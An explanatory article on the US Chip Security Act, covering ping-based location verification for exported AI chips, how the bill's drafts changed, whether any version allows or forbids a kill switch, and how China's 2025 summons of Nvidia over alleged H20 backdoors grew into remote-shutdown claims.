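# The Chip Security Act and the claim that it puts a "kill switch" in Nvidia chips

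## What is the Chip Security Act, and how would a chip's location be checked?

The Chip Security Act is a bill before the US Congress that would require checks on whether exported AI chips have ended up in places, chiefly China, where US rules do not allow them. AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. Two months later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in one of its chips. The bill has since gained a reputation as a mandate for a "kill switch", a way to turn a chip off remotely. Whether it deserves that reputation depends partly on its wording and partly on what it physically takes to find out where a chip is.

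### Export controls and smuggling

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. They allow some weaker chips, so Nvidia designed the H20, a slower relative of its H100, for Chinese customers. The H20 is the chip in the CAC's complaint. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell the stronger H200 in China, as Chow (2026) noted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

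Restricted chips still reach China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may hold a handful of chips or 10,000. The bill calls this diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow.

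Two criminal cases from March 2026 show the scale of alleged chip smuggling. The Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, a server maker and Nvidia customer, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. One of the three was a co-founder, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). A week later the department announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national over an alleged plot to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, recounts that case and another in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

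The total is much harder to estimate. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise was cautious about such figures. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which sets a minimum, but nobody knows whether the undetected part is half of the total or nine tenths of it. Another clue is a gap in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

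Chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to overseas buyers. Feldgoise says diversion is hard to detect partly because factories outside the United States make most of these chips, so a diverted chip may never pass through an American port. A chip also often goes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and he says it could be diverted at each sale. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its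 article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export.

Cotton's bill (S. 1705, introduced on 8 May 2025) is meant to close that gap. According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), it would give the Commerce Department six months to require a location verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced chips. Exporters would have to tell BIS about diversion or tampering, and the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further security mechanisms. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version (H.R. 3447) on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six others. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four Republicans and four Democrats as sponsors.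 The House committee later changed the deadlines and spelled out more ways to comply.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Suppose that a batch of chips leaves for a data centre in Malaysia and turns up in Shenzhen.

*Location verification* means checking where a chip is, or checking that it is not somewhere forbidden. It would alert somebody if a chip were not where it should be, but the chip would keep running at full speed.

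*Geofencing* makes a chip stop working, or work less well, outside an approved area. The chips in Shenzhen would slow down or stop working, possibly without anyone deciding that they should.

A *kill switch* lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. It need not depend on the chip's location, so whoever controls the switch could use it on the chips in Shenzhen or on chips that never left Malaysia.

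A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. An intruder might use one to copy data without disabling anything. A kill switch described in the manufacturer's manual would not be a backdoor, because it isn't hidden.

Geofencing, which restricts a chip's use based on where it is, needs some form of location verification, but a chip's location can be verified without geofencing. Much of the confusion probably starts when people miss this distinction. Trade coverage sometimes blurs it, as when Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing with GPS and timed signals as a way to track a chip. Policy research separates the concepts more carefully. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats location verification separately from "offline licensing", in which a chip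 needs a licence to run. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 proposal behind much of the current interest, does raise the idea of locking down or throttling chips in restricted places, but as something regulators might do in future, once chips had additional mechanisms for it.

### How a timed signal limits distance

GPS seems the obvious tool and is a poor one here. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. The leading alternative is ping-based (or delay-based) location verification, which rests on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, and a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. One check goes like this:

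1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a fresh random number, and starts a clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and tests the signature against the public key on record for that chip. A valid signature shows that the reply came from something that holds the chip's key.
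4. The server multiplies the round-trip time by the speed of the signal and halves the result, since the signal went out and back. The chip cannot be further away than that.

Suppose a customer has promised to keep a chip in Singapore, and a signal takes 10 milliseconds to make the round trip between the chip and a landmark server in the same city. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the signal covered at most 2,000 km in total, and the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If part of the route was faster than fibre, such as a radio link, the limit is still 1,500 km, because light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per millisecond and no signal can go faster. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a round trip from there would take at least 26 milliseconds in fibre and more than 17 in a vacuum.

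The check gives only a rough location. A circle with a 1,000 km radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so the check does not reveal the building or even the country. This may be enough for export control, since BIS mostly needs to know that the chip is not in China. The check also does not read the data that the chip is processing.

A slow reply, on the other hand, doesn't establish where the chip is. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is somewhere within 4,000 km by the fibre figure, a circle that contains both Singapore and Shenzhen. The chip may be in China, or it may be a few streets away behind a congested network, a roundabout cable route or a busy machine. Such delays can only lengthen the reply time, so an operator can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply, and can put landmark servers close to the big data centres. Even with these steps, the method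 can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away.

The same asymmetry protects the check against one kind of cheating. A smuggler could have an ordinary computer in Singapore forward each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen, but the forwarding would take at least those 17 milliseconds. If that computer held a copy of the chip's key, however, it could sign the challenge itself and answer in a millisecond or two while the chip worked in Shenzhen. For now, the check therefore depends on how well the key is protected. Tee and Happel warned in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They proposed identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in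 small-scale tests.

None of these steps affects the chip's ability to compute. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 (quoted at length in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) provides for a report to BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before the report is made. A failed check therefore gives investigators a lead, and the chip keeps working. This fits the physics, because a late reply is such weak evidence that a system that switched chips off in response would keep disabling honest customers' chips.

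### What CSET found

Early estimates suggested that checking chips' locations would be cheap. Transformer cited IAPS figures of under $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The servers might cost less than that, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google cloud servers.

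CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen in September 2026, is the fullest assessment so far and is noticeably less optimistic. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The two sides may differ partly because they count different things. CSET considers a whole enforcement system, including physical inspections to investigate leads from the pings.

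The researchers compared five groups of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and estimating a chip's position from the networks it connects to. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and physical inspections would detect per dollar. Inspections did not outperform pings in any of them.

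This is strong evidence about which method to choose, but weaker evidence about how much smuggling that method would stop. CSET expects smugglers to spend money on evading the checks, and counts that expense as one of the benefits because it makes smuggling less profitable. Feldgoise calls the number of smugglers it would deter "unknowable". CSET also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It therefore recommends that BIS let companies try their own methods before prescribing any, that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales, and that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

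IAPS itself has since pointed out that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because the chips are not yet plugged in (Avellar, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). This gap matters because smuggling typically happens in transit. A chip that vanishes between Malaysia and its supposed data centre will never answer a ping, and BIS would have to work out whether the chip had been stolen, the building project was delayed or a cable was not connected.

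### Audits and attestations

Pings are only one way to comply. The March 2026 committee text also allows periodic on-site audits or inventories where the chips are supposed to be. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates what bills would cost, described the options as "on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers" and put the federal cost at about $12 million. An attestation here is a formal statement that the chips are where they should be, whereas engineers use the word for a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity, as in step 2 above. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee had already listed periodic certifications by US-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries as an option.

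The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that audits work even for data centres that their owners keep off the internet for security. But audits are slow and expensive, and Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less but are easier to stage, and AI can now generate a convincing fake feed. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that an owner who knows the date of a "periodic" inspection can move things before the inspectors arrive. The warehouse of dummy servers suggests that this is a realistic concern. An attestation is weaker still, because it depends on the signer's honesty and the penalty for lying.

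The Commerce Department would choose among these methods, so the Act could take effect without any chip responding to a ping.

### The bill's progress in Congress

The bill did not advance for almost a year after its introduction. In 2025 Huizenga tried, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to attach it to that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Legislators attach other measures to the NDAA because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act did not become law that way. The Super Micro charges then gave it new urgency, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the charges became public. The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga.

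In July 2026 reports emerged that the Senate would include the bill in its version of the NDAA, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Chow reported that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation".

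Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a chip security section for the House's NDAA in June 2026. The full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but it is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. This may not matter much, since negotiators from the two chambers write a joint text.

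Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, which handles export controls in the Senate, was the last obstacle to including the bill in that text. On 3 December 2026, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Scott agreed to attach all three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says his was the final approval needed and cites a Bloomberg report that the text would come out within days. It describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the negotiated text appears to keep the choice of methods. The Act was still not law on 7 December. That day, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, had said export-control measures from Cotton and others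 were "baked into" the defence bill and had urged the Senate to pass it without delay.

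## Does any version of the bill require a kill switch?

No version of the bill requires a kill switch. The May 2025 bill came closest. It would have required the government to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work, and required the Commerce Secretary to impose any extra mechanism the Secretary found appropriate. The Secretary could therefore have mandated a kill switch without another vote in Congress. Later versions dropped the study, allowed rather than required the Secretary to impose extra mechanisms, and added a clause about kill switches. Some supporters overstate that clause by calling it a ban.

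### What the May 2025 bill required

Cotton's bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, works in two stages. Section 4(a) sets the 180-day deadline for "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" and requires diversion or tampering to be reported to BIS. Section 4(c), the second stage, adds powers to check a chip's location and ownership and to keep a register of chips and their users. Neither stage disables chips or lets anyone disable them.

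A kill switch could have come in through the second stage, section 4(b). If the bill had become law on 1 January 2026, the process would have gone like this:

1. The Commerce Secretary has until 1 January 2027 to assess, together with the Secretary of Defense, what further mechanisms chips should carry. The assessment must examine ways to prevent tampering, ways to check what kind of computing a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Secretary can add any other method.
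2. The Secretary decides, say, that chips should carry firmware that shuts them down after a failed location check. The Secretary draws up requirements for this firmware and sends Congress a report with a roadmap for introducing it. Congress does not have to approve the report.
3. The Secretary "shall" then make the firmware compulsory within two years of finishing the assessment, so by 1 January 2029 at the latest. From then on, no company may export a covered chip without it.

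To stop this, Congress would have had to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

The process could still have ended at step 1, because the word "shall" required the Secretary to act only if the assessment reached a favourable finding. The assessment was to identify what mechanisms to add, "if any", so the Secretary could have rejected them all. It also had to cover each method's effect on chip performance, the new vulnerabilities it might create and the cost of defeating it. A remote off switch would probably count as a new vulnerability, since an attacker who gained control of it could also shut down chips.

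The phrase "modify the functionality" is also broader than a kill switch. It could mean slowing a chip down, or limiting its connections to other chips so that it would be much less useful for training large models. The phrase covers only illicitly acquired chips, but the mechanism would have had to be in every exported chip, because nobody knows at the time of export which ones will be smuggled. Honest buyers therefore had some reason to care about the study.

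The House bill included the same study and also used the word "shall". The copy in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and proposals, differs from Cotton's bill mainly because it gives the Defense Department no role.

At least one American group read section 4(b) as a kill-switch provision. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, Luke O'Grady quoted the line about modifying functionality and concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch in their products. This overlooks the requirement that the Secretary first decide that such a feature is a good idea. O'Grady's next claim, that it was "very possible" policymakers would choose to require kill switches, is easier to defend. He based it on proposals for related hardware that two think tanks, RAND and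 the Center for a New American Security, had made in January 2024. RAND's ideas included offline licensing, in which each licence covers a limited amount of processing. These proposals show that the idea had serious advocates, but not that a Commerce Secretary would have agreed with them.

### What the later versions changed

The earliest known text to mention kill switches is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). An ANS, or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces the whole text of a bill. The draft is dated 15 July 2025, about two weeks before the CAC summoned Nvidia. But its file name on the House Rules Committee's website suggests that the committee posted it only around 28 August, so it was probably not public when the CAC acted. The text before Congress at that point was still the May bill, which included the functionality study.

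Huizenga's proposed NDAA amendment of 29 August 2025 is a tidier version of the July draft, although it still contains a bracketed question from the drafters about what record the Secretary is supposed to keep. The committee version followed in March 2026 and Huizenga's second NDAA amendment in June. The main changes were these:

| Text | Location or diversion checks due | Further mechanisms | Clause on disabling features |
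| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bill as introduced, May 2025 | 180 days after enactment | Secretary "shall" require them | None |
| Draft substitute, July 2025 | One year | "Shall" | Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch |
| NDAA amendment, August 2025 | One year | "Shall" | Act does not require Commerce to require one |
| House committee version, March 2026 | One year | "May" | Clause on mechanisms that affect how a chip functions |
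| NDAA amendment, June 2026 | One year | "May" | Act does not direct Commerce to require one |

The drafters seem to have removed the functionality study by July, judging by how that month's mark-up of the May bill renumbers the list of methods. The clean August text and Huizenga's June 2026 amendment both lack the study, but they still require the Secretary to examine "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" for preventing unauthorised use of chips. Commerce would no longer have to study disabling features, but it could choose to.

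The purpose of the further mechanisms also became narrower. In the May bill, they were to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use and serve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate. The June 2026 amendment lists detecting illegal diversion, monitoring smuggling intermediaries and improving compliance with export law, along with goals such as keeping the US lead in technology. Because a kill switch hinders use but doesn't detect anything, it fits the purposes in the May bill much better than those in the amendment.

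The change from "shall" to "may" came after the kill-switch clause. The July and August texts required the Secretary to impose any enhancements judged appropriate in the assessment, while the March 2026 committee version that Rehman quoted says "may". This removes the obligation in step 3, so the Secretary could find a mechanism appropriate and decide not to require it. Commerce could still require one without a further vote in Congress.

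The later texts also delay the assessment of further mechanisms, which was due after one year in the May bill and is now due after two. In the August 2025 version, the report on the assessment was due a year before the assessment. The June 2026 amendment gives both two years. Commerce would then have up to two more years to act, so Rehman put the worst case at about four years after enactment. She objects to the delay because she wants stronger checks on chips sooner.

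The duty to report failed checks is weaker in the June amendment. The March text required Commerce to include it in the final rule, but under the June text the rule "may include" it, so a failed check might not lead to a report, let alone a shutdown. Commerce would also first have to recommend a set of mechanisms to Congress, 210 days after enactment, and the required checks would have to be consistent with those recommendations.

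Under the July and August 2025 versions, the Act also cannot be read as requiring Commerce to mandate a "hardware-based" location check. The June 2026 version refers instead to checks that require "physical changes to hardware". The new wording is clearer because a ping, which relies on a secret key already in the chip, could arguably count as hardware-based. But the clause offers little protection against a kill switch, because it covers only location verification and a manufacturer might be able to add a kill switch through firmware.

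### Does the Act forbid a kill switch?

Some supporters say the bill forbids a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, an article from the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, answers the charge that the bill requires a backdoor, kill switch or spyware by saying that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". *Action Alert* (2026), which the advocacy group FDD Action published the day before the March committee vote, is a little more careful. It says a rule of construction "ensures" that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

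The June 2026 amendment includes a rule of construction, which is a clause about how to interpret a law. Under this clause, nothing in the chip security section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

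Read literally, the rule of construction only means that the Act does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch. Commerce could then study disabling features under the catch-all, find one appropriate and use its "may" power to require it. This would not violate the rule, because the Act would not have directed Commerce to do so. If the drafters had wanted a ban, they could have written that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch.

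The supporters' reading is still reasonable. To impose a kill switch under the Act, Commerce would have to argue that the general words "enhanced chip security mechanisms" include one, even though another clause singles out kill switches as something the Act does not call for. Courts often let a specific provision prevail over a general one. The same list also provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States, and Congress presumably doesn't mean that Commerce is free to do so anyway. If that item limits Commerce's power, the kill-switch item probably does too.

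Supporters could add a weaker argument, that the clause would be pointless if it only said Commerce had no duty to require a kill switch, since nothing else in the later texts orders one. But the Act still says that Commerce "shall" require some chip security mechanism, and its definition of that term is open-ended. Without the clause, somebody could argue that Commerce had to choose a kill switch if nothing else worked well enough. The clause mattered even more in July 2025, when "shall" also applied to the further mechanisms, because it meant that a favourable assessment would not oblige Commerce to impose a kill switch.

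The sponsors may well have intended the broader reading, but even on that reading the ban is only implied, so "explicitly forbids" is wrong even if the supporters are right about how a court would rule. The clause makes explicit only that the Act does not *require* a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund also writes that the Act "bans backdoors, kill switches, and spyware", but neither "backdoor" nor "spyware" appears in Huizenga's August 2025 or June 2026 text. The closest wording concerns cybersecurity, and the June text loosened it by adding "meaningfully".

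The Fund's article was online by December 2025 and presents the clause as part of "the bill's text", but the official bill had no such clause until the committee rewrote it in March 2026. The Fund's quotation matches Huizenga's August 2025 amendment, which Congress had not adopted.

The Fund has a stronger argument when it points out that pings would not affect how a chip runs. But pings are only one method Commerce might choose, and the dispute over the clause is about whether it could also choose a harsher one.

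Even on the broader reading, the clause would restrict only what Commerce does under this Act. It would not stop a company from building a kill switch voluntarily, or remove the powers Commerce already has under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of this kind. Another item on the same list in the June amendment provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to limit "any other enforcement authority" under that law or any other.

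Those existing powers are considerable. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), its cost estimate for the March version, notes that exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence from BIS and that BIS does not start from a presumption of approval. It therefore treats the bill's chip security requirements as conditions for obtaining or keeping a licence. It mentions no shutdown feature among the mechanisms that Commerce might require. BIS can already attach conditions to licences, but the Chip Security Act would not settle whether the 2018 law allows BIS to make a kill switch one of them.

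A company might also find it hard to hold Commerce to the rule of construction in court. The June amendment applies section 1762 of the 2018 law to the new requirements. That section exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions companies normally use to challenge federal regulations. A company could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its legal powers, but such cases are hard to win.

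## How did the bill become a remote-shutdown claim in China?

On 31 July 2025, the CAC said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, and that unnamed US experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies mature. It never claimed that the Chip Security Act required remote shutdown, but other people then merged its two statements. Their mistake was somewhat understandable, because Foster, one of the House bill's two lead sponsors, had told Reuters in early May that he wanted to stop chips from starting without a licence. By the time he and Huizenga introduced the bill, which did not include that requirement, some technology sites had already described his plan as a kill switch.

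### The CAC's four sentences

The CAC's statement is four sentences long. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), an article on a site about Chinese technology policy, translates it in full.

The CAC began by announcing that serious security problems with Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It did not describe the problems or say who had found them.

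The CAC then wrote that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in advanced chips exported from the United States. In the slightly stronger Chinese wording, which DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) reproduces, the lawmakers wanted a rule that such chips *must* have these features (必须配备). This is a fair description of the Chip Security Act as it then stood, although the CAC named neither the bill nor its sponsors.

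The CAC mentioned remote shutdown only in the third sentence, where it said that experts "in the US AI field" had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The CAC did not claim that any lawmaker had asked for remote shutdown. It also did not quite claim that the H20 had the feature, since Nvidia could have a mature technology without building it into that chip.

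In the last sentence, the CAC cited three Chinese laws and said it had summoned Nvidia that day to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20 chips sold in China and to submit supporting material. This is the first mention of the H20, and in this translation the CAC assumes the risks exist. A later Reuters summary in The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* is softer, reporting that the CAC had asked Nvidia to explain *whether* the H20 had any backdoor risks.

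### What a summons means in Chinese law

The Chinese term for the summons is *yuetan* (约谈), an official call to come in and talk. Geopolitechs explains that it is not normally a penalty. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law each let regulators summon a company after finding significant security risks, which the company must then address. The relevant articles cover companies that run networks or process data, so they only loosely fit a company that sells chips. None of the articles requires the regulator to publish its evidence, at least as Geopolitechs quotes them.

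The fines are tiny for Nvidia, which had earned $17 billion in China in its previous financial year. A company that refuses to fix a flaw in its products, or causes harm by failing to fix it, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000).

A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat. The CAC began reviewing Micron, an American memory-chip maker, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some Chinese companies that ran critical infrastructure had to stop using Micron's products, and many others became wary of them. Geopolitechs noted that Chinese officials had not mentioned such a review of Nvidia. It expected a review to become more likely if Washington kept pushing location verification and Nvidia failed to satisfy the CAC.

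### Where the shutdown idea came from

On 5 May 2025, three days before Cotton introduced the Senate bill, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Foster planned to have US regulators write two sets of rules. One would make sure that chips were where their export licences allowed them to be. The other would stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

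Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the tracking technology. Independent technical experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Reuters described the boot lock as more complex to build, and Foster said only that it was time to start discussing both efforts.

The CAC may have had this article in mind. It cites American experts and discusses both tracking technology that is already in Nvidia's chips and a way to stop chips from working. But the experts vouched only for the tracking. If the CAC did rely on the article, it stretched their endorsement to cover disabling chips, which Reuters had presented as harder. The one expert quoted by name, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, talked about using location checks to decide which chips BIS should investigate, not about disabling any.

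CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster's English-language service, suggests the same source. It reports the CAC's claim about experts and then Foster's remark that much of the tracking technology is already built in. The CAC might instead have meant the 2024 think-tank papers from RAND, the Center for a New American Security or IAPS. The word "mature" fits these less well, because they mostly proposed controls that chipmakers had not yet adopted.

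Foster's boot lock became something to study. In Foster's talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), given on 31 May, he told his audience that the new bill had "a study but not a mandate" for what he called hardware-enforced, time-limited licensing. So at least one of the sponsors saw the bill's functionality study as a route to chips that would stop working. He described the mechanism roughly like this:

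1. An authority issues each chip a licence to operate that lasts, say, six months. Only the holder of a secret cryptographic key can issue one.
2. Whenever the chip boots, it compares the licence's expiry date with a clock that the owner can't change. Foster said that Nvidia's modules already contained a suitable timer.
3. If the licence is still valid, the chip starts. If not, it refuses.

Suppose the authority issues a licence on 1 January and learns in February that smugglers have taken the chip to Shenzhen. It can decline to renew the licence, without sending the chip a command or even being able to reach it. The chip then fails the first time somebody restarts it after the end of June. Such a lock would still be a kill switch, though a much slower one than the phrase "remote shutdown" suggests.

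Foster presented the technology as unfinished. The lock works only if the owner can't bypass the chip's secure start-up process, and he had found references in Nvidia's public documents to a debug mode that appeared to allow this. He was also uneasy about letting the US president alone decide who got a licence, so he suggested splitting the key among, for example, six countries, any four of which could issue licences together. This would do little to reassure Beijing, since Foster named China first among the countries he wanted to keep the technology away from.

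Time-limited licensing would also matter more than tracking to a Chinese company that had bought its H20s legally. A location check would confirm that the chips were where they were allowed to be, but an expiring licence would give the licensing authority power over them for as long as the company used them. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and cleared them again in July. If the chips had needed renewable licences, a similar reversal could have affected chips already running in Chinese data centres.

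Foster still wants this. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he intended to introduce a stricter bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also reported that a chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. His plan for a second bill suggests that the Chip Security Act does not already require this. But the plan also makes it reasonable for Chinese officials to worry that location checks are a first step, because Foster himself has described them that way.

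### How the claims merged

Journalists called Foster's plan a "kill switch" before China said anything about it. Zuhair, in *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China*, used the phrase in his headline on the hardware site Wccftech. HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, which drew on the Reuters interview, described the boot lock as "a kill switch of sorts". Both descriptions reasonably reflected what Foster wanted. When he and his colleagues introduced the bill on 15 May, Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described it as requiring technology to verify chips' locations. The earlier label probably stuck because few readers had reason to compare the plan with the bill.

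After the summons, some reports presented the CAC's remark about mature technology as a statement about what was inside the chip. Caixin, a Chinese business news group, reported in its *CX Briefing* (2025) that the CAC had "asserted" that the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because of tracking and shutdown technologies built into it. In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) quoted a garbled news report, which said experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "can remotely shut down the technology". One of his readers asked whether that was even possible. The Associated Press was more careful overall. Its report, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), opened with concerns that H20 chips "can be tracked and turned off remotely", but later attributed shutdown to the experts and tracking to the lawmakers.

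Other writers attributed the shutdown feature to Congress. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, wrote that US lawmakers had highlighted both location tracking and remote shutdown in proposed legislation. All About Industries, a trade site, described a US bill "mandating the installation of backdoors in exported chips". No version of the bill mandates backdoors. Chen's claim is more accurate, given Foster's interview and the study in the May bill, but it is still too strong.

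Chinese state media were at first more accurate than some of this coverage. Xinhua's English report, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), distinguished the lawmakers' call for tracking from the experts' claim about shutdown. CGTN did the same and correctly described Cotton's bill as a location verification measure.

A commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" appeared on 1 August. It demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence* quotes another line, that Huang "must act on what he has said". News outlets around the world attributed the piece to People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper. The China Media Project, which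 studies Chinese media, says this "never happened". Reuters and The Asia Business Daily both say the commentary appeared on a social media account connected with the paper. A post there would carry less official weight than an article in the newspaper, so the headlines may have made the commentary sound more authoritative than it was.

The claim became much more definite on 10 August, in an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The article argued that Nvidia's chips could achieve "remote shutdown" through a hardware "backdoor", The Standard reported. It cited a US surveillance initiative from 1992 and the bill introduced in May to support its warnings about remote control (Tech Edition, 2025). Yuyuan Tantian thus treated a bill about finding smuggled chips as evidence that an American company could switch off chips it had sold legally.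 The article also called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" and told consumers that they could choose not to buy it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Nvidia's H20 chips not safe for China* (2025).

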